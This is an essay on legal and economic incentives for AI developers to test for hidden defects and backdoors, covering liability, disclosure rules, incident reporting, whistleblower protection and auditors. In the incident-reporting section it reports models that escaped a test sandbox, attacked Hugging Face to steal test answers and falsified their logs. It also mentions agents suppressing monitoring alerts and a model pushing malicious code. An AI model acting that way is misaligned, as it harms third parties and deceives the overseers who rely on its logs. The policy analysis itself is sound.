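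British banks could dismiss complaints about fraud, which should have worked to their advantage. Yet Anderson and Moore report that they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Their explanation is moral hazard. Staff knew that the bank would not take complaints seriously, so they became careless, and a great deal of fraud followed. Anderson and Moore give no amounts, and a comparison of two countries can't rule out other differences between them. But the case shows that a company can spend heavily on security and still spend the money badly when it can dismiss the complaints that would help it find weaknesses. An AI developer that can dismiss reports of odd behaviour as unprovable is in much the same position.

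The United States later tried a more precise rule. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The card networks then moved the loss to the shop if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. Petrol stations had until April 2021 because new readers for pumps were expensive. The number of shops accepting chip cards rose from about 400,000 to roughly three million in three years. Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers was 87% lower than in September 2015.

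Criminals adapted to the chip readers. According to Federal Reserve figures, card fraud in person fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, but fraud online and by telephone rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total losses went up. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip readers didn't cause all of the increase in remote fraud. There was also no comparison group, and shops that bought readers early may have been more careful in other ways. Still, a shift to remote fraud is plausible, because a chip doesn't stop a thief from typing a stolen number into a website.

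The 2015 shift worked like a duty to test. It specified one cheap precaution, made its absence easy to prove, and got it adopted quickly. A similar rule for AI models could probably make every large developer run a particular backdoor scan within a year or two. Attackers would then have reason to plant defects the scan isn't designed to detect.

Britain's newest rule is closer to strict liability. It covers scams in which a criminal tricks someone into authorising a bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund these victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. They can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud, or was grossly careless and not vulnerable.

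Victims got more of their money back under the rule. Banks returned 86% of the losses it covered in its first three months, compared with 62% of all such losses in 2023, when many banks were following a voluntary code. The two percentages cover somewhat different sets of scams. The evidence that the rule prevented fraud is weaker. According to the trade body UK Finance, losses were about £451 million in 2024, 2% lower than the year before, and in the first half of 2025 they were 12% higher than a year earlier. Losses might have risen more without the rule.

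The effect is probably weak partly because most of these scams begin on social media and other websites, whose owners pay none of the refunds. Banks can block a suspicious transfer but can't take down a fraudulent advertisement. If the law made deployers pay for harm caused by backdoors in closed models, victims might get compensation, but the developers, who could have found the defects, might not change their behavior.

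### When victims cannot trace the harm

Liability works only if somebody connects the harm to the defect. In the earlier case, victims can trace one harm in seven and courts then award full damages, so the developer bears about 14.3% of the harm. It would act on an alarm, but it wouldn't buy the test. The test would save it $1.71 million in damages, but alarms would cost it $1.11 million. The net saving of about $0.6 million is less than the test's $1 million price.

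Economists have a standard correction, which Polinsky and Shavell set out in a 1998 article. If victims win one case in seven, the court multiplies the damages by seven. The developer then pays $14 billion for a $2 billion harm, but only one time in seven, so on average its payments equal the harm it does. The test is then worth $10.9 million to the developer, the same as to society.

To set damages at seven times the harm, a court has to know that victims can trace only one harm in seven, and nobody counts the harms they fail to trace. If the true figure were one in three, the developer would pay 2.3 times the harm on average and might keep useful models off the market. American courts also limit such awards. Punitive damages usually require reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should seldom reach ten times the victim's compensation. Seven-fold damages stay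 within that limit, but if victims could trace only one harm in twenty, the correct award would far exceed it.

Multiplied damages also make hiding evidence more profitable. Suppose the developer doesn't run the test and could halve the tracing rate by keeping fewer records. That would save it an average of about $1.4 million under ordinary damages and $10 million under seven-fold damages.

It may be better to make more harm traceable. If victims could trace one harm in five, ordinary damages would make the developer pay for 20% of the harm, which is enough for it to buy the test without a multiplier. Records of what a model did and for whom would help. The developer or deployer of a closed model can keep them, but nobody can keep complete records for a model that anyone can download.

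Some harms will never lead to a lawsuit. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the examples of misinformation and election interference, where no particular person has a claim. A secret loyalty in a popular assistant would be similar. If nobody sues, multiplying damages by seven has no effect.

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy, but also concedes that liability doesn't supply public goods such as new detection methods, and recommends prizes and subsidies for safety research.

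### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose the defect could do $100 billion of harm, the developer has $10 billion in assets, and a suitable test costs $100 million. The other figures stay the same. The test prevents $600 million of expected harm, so society gains almost $500 million after paying for it. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so the test saves it only $60 million in expected losses, or about $59 million after the cost of alarms. It would therefore lose money by paying for the test, even with full liability and perfect tracing. Compulsory insurance is one answer to the problem of developers that are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all the harm they are liable for.

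On these numbers, a richer developer, with assets of about $17 billion, would buy the test. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If it still had that sum when the harm occurred, it would gain about $485 million from the test. But if victims could trace the harm only one time in seven, the gain would fall to about $68 million, and the company would again do better to skip the test. A multiplier couldn't help, because a single award would already take everything the company had. Poor tracing and limited assets therefore worsen each other's effects, although a $100 billion disaster would attract more investigators than a small one.

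Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here. A developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm could, for example, spend $10 million to cut the chance to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. The $200 million option is clearly best for society. Under strict liability, the cost of each option plus the developer's own expected loss comes to $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it picks the cheapest. Under negligence, it has a reason to take more care, because it will keep its $5 billion if a jury finds it was careful.

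On these figures, that is only partly true. If the $50 million option is enough to satisfy a jury, the developer will choose it over an expected cost of $60 million. But if a jury would accept only the $200 million option, the developer will spend $10 million and risk being held liable. A standard of care that is too expensive for a judgment-proof firm therefore works no better than strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule, and adds that a company facing a ruinous judgment might take even bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive.

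Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. If a model does a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system manipulates patients into joining a risky drug trial. The patients would get compensation for their injuries, and the developer would also pay for having created a system that deceives people.

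This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as the most a developer could insure, but with ten near misses, only ten times as large. In the example above, the harm is ten times the developer's assets, so there would have to be at least ten near misses per catastrophe, or seventy if victims could trace only one near miss in seven. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that never happened.

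Defects that arise by accident may give that many warnings, but a backdoor may give none, because whoever planted it has good reason to save it for one large attack. Weil recognises that a model which understood its situation could also behave well until it had a chance at something bigger. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would turn to government approval of models instead.

Liability also has a gap for near misses. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code into a real software project, but AISI found no resulting harm, so probably nobody had a loss to sue over. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case, in which a model keeps breaking into a company's database and the company has to spend money protecting itself. American tort law offers no remedy without physical damage or lost data, and Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might have to create a new duty of care.

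### The law in December 2026

The European Union is about to apply strict liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software and AI systems as products and covers those placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order a company to hand over evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if the company refuses, if it broke mandatory safety rules, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume the defect, the link or both. These provisions should increase the share of harm that victims can trace.

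The directive helps much less with several kinds of hidden defect. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a company whose coding assistant wrote insecure programs cannot claim, and neither can someone who lost money through slanted advice. The directive keeps the state-of-the-art defence, although member states may remove it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplied it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for it, which gives deployers of open-weight models some reason to test them.

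The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to sue over carelessness for a wider range of losses. After the recent incidents with AI agents, some politicians want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, including how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build and use a model.

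The United States relies mainly on judge-made law in each state. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, above all for children, when it was not. A state that sues over what a company told the public may not have to trace every injury, so such cases could address harms too scattered for private claims.

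So far, Congress has only drafts to consider. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). "Unintended" covers behaviour from hidden defects that nobody at the company planned or knew about, but a backdoor that an employee planted on purpose might be harder to include.

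The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model state bill that would treat advanced AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, with strict liability for catastrophic harm. Courts are unlikely to go that far on their own. Ramakrishnan explains that they have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, and that many courts exclude activities in common use. A legislature can ignore both limits. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), stresses that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. When the damage is that large, the developer is also most likely to be judgment-proof, so strict liability gives it the least incentive to test.

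Anthropic has changed its position on liability. In 2024, Weil recounts, it told California legislators that a developer should share liability after a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice and the shortfall had materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objected that best practice in such a young field might not be good enough. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the law require developers to test their most capable models and bring in an outside evaluator. Compliance would not give them immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the call for mandatory testing in November 2026.

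If developers remain liable after passing the required tests, they would still pay for harm from defects the tests missed, which avoids the main weakness of a safe harbour. But the framework requires tests for only four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes any of these worse. A model that quietly favoured one company or government in its advice could pass all of those tests, and its victims would have to discover the bias before they could sue.

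## Requiring disclosure without discouraging testing

The developer is usually best placed to find a hidden defect, so one obvious remedy is to make developers publish their test results. But a developer can publish only the results it has, and if bad results cost it sales, a duty to publish them gives it a reason not to test.

### How a duty to publish can backfire

Suppose a developer is about to sell a model that has an 80% chance of being sound. The model would earn $100 million if a test showed it was sound, $20 million if a test showed it was defective, and $80 million if no test result was disclosed. The test costs $10 million and is always right.

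If the developer must publish the result, testing brings its average earnings to 0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $84 million before paying for the test. That is only $4 million more than it would earn without testing, so it doesn't buy the test. If it may withhold a bad result, it earns $80 million from a defective model instead of $20 million. Its average earnings rise to $96 million, which is $16 million more than it would earn without testing, so it buys the test.

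In this example, customers don't treat silence as bad news, but they do in the full model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). In that model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will do, and some firms can do so more cheaply than others. Customers can't tell whether a silent firm skipped the test or is hiding the result, so they judge every silent firm by the average risk of all silent firms.

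Suspicious customers widen the gap between the two rules instead of solving the problem. Suppose half of developers can test for $10 million and the rest would have to pay far more than a test is worth. If silence is legal, the silent developers are the untested half and the tenth of all developers that tested and found a defect. A third of their models are defective, up from a fifth. If profit falls steadily from $80 million at a 20% chance of a defect to $20 million at certainty, a silent developer earns $70 million and the test is worth $24 million. If disclosure is compulsory, a silent developer is one that hasn't tested, so the test is still worth $4 million.

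Polinsky and Shavell prove that either requiring disclosure or permitting silence can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gets bad news to customers, but it gives firms too little reason to test. When demand is linear, for example, a firm's gain from testing is half of society's, because the firm can't charge customers for all the benefit they get from the information. Permitting silence encourages firms to test more, and customers then hear more good news.

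Extra good news from testing is worth little when the concern is hidden defects. Firms in the economic model learn about a risk but do nothing to reduce it, so a developer that finds a defect and keeps quiet sells the AI model anyway. Real developers might repair the AI model or hold it back, which would make private testing more useful. But a developer that bears only 5% of the harm, as in the running example, would ignore the defect.

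Liability doesn't necessarily stop mandatory disclosure from discouraging testing. Under negligence, firms in the model take due care, so they never owe damages and behave as they would without liability. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because customers expect compensation for any harm and so don't care about test results. This holds only if the developer compensates every victim in full. If victims can trace only one harm in seven, or the developer can't pay, customers care about test results again and mandatory disclosure again discourages testing.

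Disclosure rules therefore need to require testing too. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should always make them disclose what they find. In the example, a developer that has to test and publish expects to earn $74 million after paying for the test, compared with $80 million if it breaks the rule by not testing. The expected penalty for skipping the test must exceed that $6 million difference to make the developer comply.

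Existing testing requirements also have gaps. American regulators require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test flame resistance but not smoke toxicity. A law that required one particular backdoor scan would leave similar gaps.

A duty to disclose test results discourages testing more strongly among sellers who already suspect a problem. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, give the example of a homeowner who thinks there may be water under the foundations. If the law makes sellers reveal any survey, owners of good houses commission too many surveys to set themselves apart, while owners with reason to worry avoid them and hope to pass for average. A developer that has just caught an employee tampering with training data has the greatest need to test, but like the worried homeowner,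 it has a reason to avoid testing.

Bar-Gill and Porat also analyse a compromise in which sellers must reveal what they found, but only after the sale. Sellers then have more reason to investigate than if they had to disclose before the sale, but less than if they could stay silent. The compromise would work less well for AI models, because customers who pay monthly can cancel once they learn what the seller found.

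Requiring developers to report bad results to a regulator may be a better compromise. Suppose the regulator keeps the results confidential but makes the developer repair a defective model at a cost of $20 million. A defective model then earns $60 million, the average after testing is $92 million, and the test is worth $12 million. The developer therefore runs the test and has to repair any defect it finds. In this example, the arrangement works as long as the repair costs less than $30 million.

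### What breach notices and published flaws achieved

Since 2003, American states have required companies to notify people whose personal data they lose. States passed these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using Federal Trade Commission data for 2002 to 2009, and estimates that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

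Company breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known, so the laws prevented perhaps 2% of all identity theft. Identity theft cost Americans $56 billion in 2005, so if losses fell in the same proportion, the laws could have saved up to about $1.2 billion a year.

Aniket Kesari of New York University later examined which parts of the laws worked, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. Kesari used synthetic control, which compares a state that adopts a provision with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its earlier rates of identity theft.

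Kesari found that neither requiring companies to tell consumers about data breaches nor giving consumers the right to sue had much effect on reports of identity theft. But requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports by about 10%. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%, perhaps because people who receive many warnings about such breaches stop reading them. However, Kesari measured reports rather than thefts, so some of the increase could come from worried people reporting more.

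The result on regulators probably carries over to AI better than the result on consumers. People who learn that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, yet the Home Depot study found no sign that shoppers switched to a competitor. Someone who learns that an assistant may contain a backdoor can do little except stop using it. A regulator can demand records, compare reports from several developers and order a repair. It can also handle more false alarms than the public, though the 4% increase suggests that developers should not have to report every strange answer.

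The theory predicts that companies will look less hard for breaches once they have to report them, but neither study shows whether they did. Not knowing about a breach protects a company only partly, because criminals use the stolen data, and banks or journalists often trace the fraud back to the company. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no such trail, so the 6% and 10% figures may overstate what a similar law would do for AI models.

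In a 2010 article, Ashish Arora and three co-authors compared how quickly software vendors released patches (corrections to the software) before and after a flaw became public. They used records from CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, and from SecurityFocus, a public database. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was almost two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

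Publication can help attackers too. In an earlier study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora and two colleagues found that when a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers could use the patch to find the flaw, and many users had not yet installed it. People who find flaws therefore usually tell the vendor first and publish after a deadline, which is 45 days at CERT/CC.

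AI developers often couldn't repair the model by such a deadline, but they could block the trigger, as Khilar did by deleting part of it from incoming prompts. The developer of a closed model could add such a filter for all users within days, while users of an open-weight model would each have to install it themselves. Publishing a planted trigger reveals less to attackers than publishing a software flaw, because the attacker who planted it already knows it. The main danger is that other people will start using it. An accidental defect is more like an ordinary software flaw, because attackers may first learn of it from publication.

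### What the new AI laws ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

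SB 53 doesn't require developers to search for hidden defects, and it lets them choose their own tests and thresholds for concern. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A backdoor that did $2 billion of damage by launching an attack would qualify, but a secret loyalty that slanted advice to millions of people probably would not, and neither would a coding assistant whose insecure programs human criminals later exploited.

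SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. If SB 53 did require the $10 million test in the example, the developer would save $6 million by skipping it and risk a fine of up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the penalty for a first violation could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, that would be up to $20 million. SB 53 also dropped a requirement to disclose details of testing, according to the same comparison.

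Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks also rewards those that promise less. In an early dispute, reported by Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. The framework called for special protection against models that deceive, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities, once a model reached a high level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the wording. Whoever was right, developers can avoid such disputes by writing vaguer frameworks.

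New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model, requiring published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets the state seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to KPMG.

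Europe comes closest to imposing a duty to test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also try to prevent models from deceiving evaluators, and their security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering. Searching for backdoors would fit into this work, but the code doesn't specifically require it.

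The European Commission's AI Office receives the full reports, while the public may see only summaries. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum is $600 million. A fine of this size would outweigh the $6 million saved by skipping the test if the developer thought it had more than a 1% chance of getting caught.

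| Rule | Duty to search for hidden defects | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None; developers choose how to assess catastrophic risk | The public sees summaries; the state receives incident reports and summaries about internal use in confidence | $1 million per violation | No publicly known penalty; filings are confidential |
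| RAISE Act | None; much the same approach | The public and the state, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code | A general duty to evaluate, but no specific search for backdoors | The AI Office; summaries for the public in some cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Power to fine since August 2026; no publicly known fine |

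Supporters of the American laws see them mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving officials some power to check it. This approach is reasonable when nobody knows which tests work best, but if a developer never searches for backdoors, its disclosures will contain no evidence about them.

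### When an incident has to be reported

Requiring incident reports seems to avoid discouraging testing because the reports concern events that have already happened. California's first major case showed how much depends on the definition of an incident.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

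An official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and takes place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

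This exception makes sense because a developer that had to report every deception in a test to the state could report fewer by running fewer tests for deception. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the outside investigators it let in found that agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs. The state could arguably have read the exception more narrowly, though it would still have needed to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. A clearer law would exempt what a model does inside a test and require a report whenever the model gets out of the test or affects anyone else.

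The state has since collected more information by other means. The attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident. If the definitions are the same, the public heard about roughly a third of the incidents. The subpoena illustrates Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which only the state can find out what a silent firm knows, because it can compel testimony.

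The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the case doesn't rest on SB 53. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair competition law by each defendant, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The profits and the order could matter far more than the penalties, depending on how a court counts violations.

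The lawsuit may also lead other developers to disclose less. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own announcement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. If a developer's published research becomes evidence against it, its rivals have a reason not to do such research, or at least not to publish it.

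American aviation handles this problem by separating reports from punishment. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. A similar rule for AI could stop the state from fining a developer based on a test result it promptly reported, while leaving the developer liable for any harm to others. The rule should not protect developers that ignore what they find.

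California's confidential reports partly solve this problem. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Confidentiality reduces the commercial cost of reporting, but it prevents outsiders from seeing whether developers comply. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Officials could publish the number and general type of reports from each developer. That would show which developers never file any, without describing a trigger or a security weakness.

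Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, prefer mandatory reporting to stricter liability, partly because insurers need data on incidents. They point out that most American companies never had to report cyberattacks other than breaches of personal data, so after two decades there was still little good evidence on which defences worked. A broad duty to report AI incidents could avoid repeating that mistake, but SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that it will produce very little data. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

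### Protecting the people who find defects

Employees may know about a defect that no test has found, as Volkswagen's engineers did. Someone at an AI company could notice that a colleague had planted a secret loyalty in a model.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and notices suspicious examples would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the protected group. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a model that secretly favours one company may not violate any law.

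SB 53 gives the employees it covers some useful protections. Large developers must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the whistleblower monthly updates. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, unless a report accuses them. That exception matters if an executive planted the defect. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the law protects only disclosures about a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, so an employee who reports that a model gives slanted advice may get no protection.

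Europe's broader whistleblower directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Outside researchers don't share a developer's fear of losing sales, but they have weaker protection. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and the law doesn't stop a developer from suing the person who found the problem or closing their account. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't bind private companies. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into AI bias and other harmful outputs from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It thought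 the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their platforms.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow set rules for reporting flaws. The EU code includes a version of this promise for outside evaluators to whom signatories give access. A law could make the promise compulsory and require developers to acknowledge reports by a deadline. The protection would still need limits, such as a ban on reading other users' data, because an attacker could also claim to be doing research.

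Such protection could also lead developers to test more. In the earlier example, a $10 million test was worth only $4 million to a developer that had to publish the result. If outsiders found and published the defects in half of the defective models that developers release untested, one untested model in ten would earn $20 million instead of $80 million, lowering the average from $80 million to $74 million. Testing and publishing would still bring in $84 million, so the test would now be worth the $10 million it costs.

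Outsiders are unlikely to find half of the backdoors in closed models. They have a better chance with open-weight models and with defects that show up across many users' conversations.

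## Choosing and paying independent auditors

When a developer publishes its own test results, readers have to trust the company that gains most from good news. An outside audit helps only if the auditor is likely to find a defect and willing to report it. Both depend on who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may examine, who checks the auditor's work, and who sees the report. In most industries, the company being audited picks and pays its own auditor.

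### Seals and certificates that sellers paid for

In the early 2000s, websites could pay for a seal that told visitors they were trustworthy. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the sites deserved the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's computers gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed any software the site offered and checked it for spyware.

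Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads. This was because dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking honest and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, not because the seal made sites worse.

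TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, because it earned a fee for each certificate it issued and nothing for a refusal. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. That may be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's rules were about privacy policies, and a site could follow them and still send hundreds of emails a week. Similarly, a model could pass even a flawless audit for cyberattack risk and still have a secret loyalty, because the audit's standard didn't cover it.

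A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to show that its sites were more trustworthy than average. It built up a backlog, attracted few members and eventually stopped taking applications. Strict certifiers may therefore struggle to survive when sellers can choose a lenient one or none.

Software security has a similar history. In the 1980s, American government staff evaluated products at public expense under a scheme called the Orange Book. They were cautious and slow, and products were often out of date by the time they passed. NATO governments then set up the Common Criteria, under which vendors usually pay commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* reports that vendors look for the most lenient laboratory. National agencies license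 the laboratories but hesitate to withdraw a licence, even after a scandal, because they fear undermining confidence in the whole scheme. The paper doesn't measure how many bad products passed, so its evidence is weaker than Edelman's.

A law requiring every developer to be audited would remove one of these problems, since careless developers would no longer be the most likely to seek an audit. But developers could still shop for a lenient auditor.

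### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on fixing this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting industrial plants there to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. An auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while doing one properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

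Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the team made four changes:

- It assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- It paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
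- It sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, it paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. When the engineers measured again, they found that 59% did. Most of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors reported 84% of readings as legal, but the engineers found that only 56% were. The new system cut this gap by 81%.

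Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors joining the experiment.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where they exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they exceeded it by less than half. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call the benefit figure tentative.

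The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Two years is also too short to know whether auditors and engineers would eventually have colluded.

### Six developers and few auditors

Duflo and colleagues believe that third-party auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market that uses them, but they don't claim that the same reform would work everywhere. For AI models, the biggest obstacle is re-checking the auditor's work. A second team can measure the same chimney and get close to the right answer, but a second auditor looking for a backdoor may use the same tools as the first and miss it for the same reason, so a second clean report adds little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

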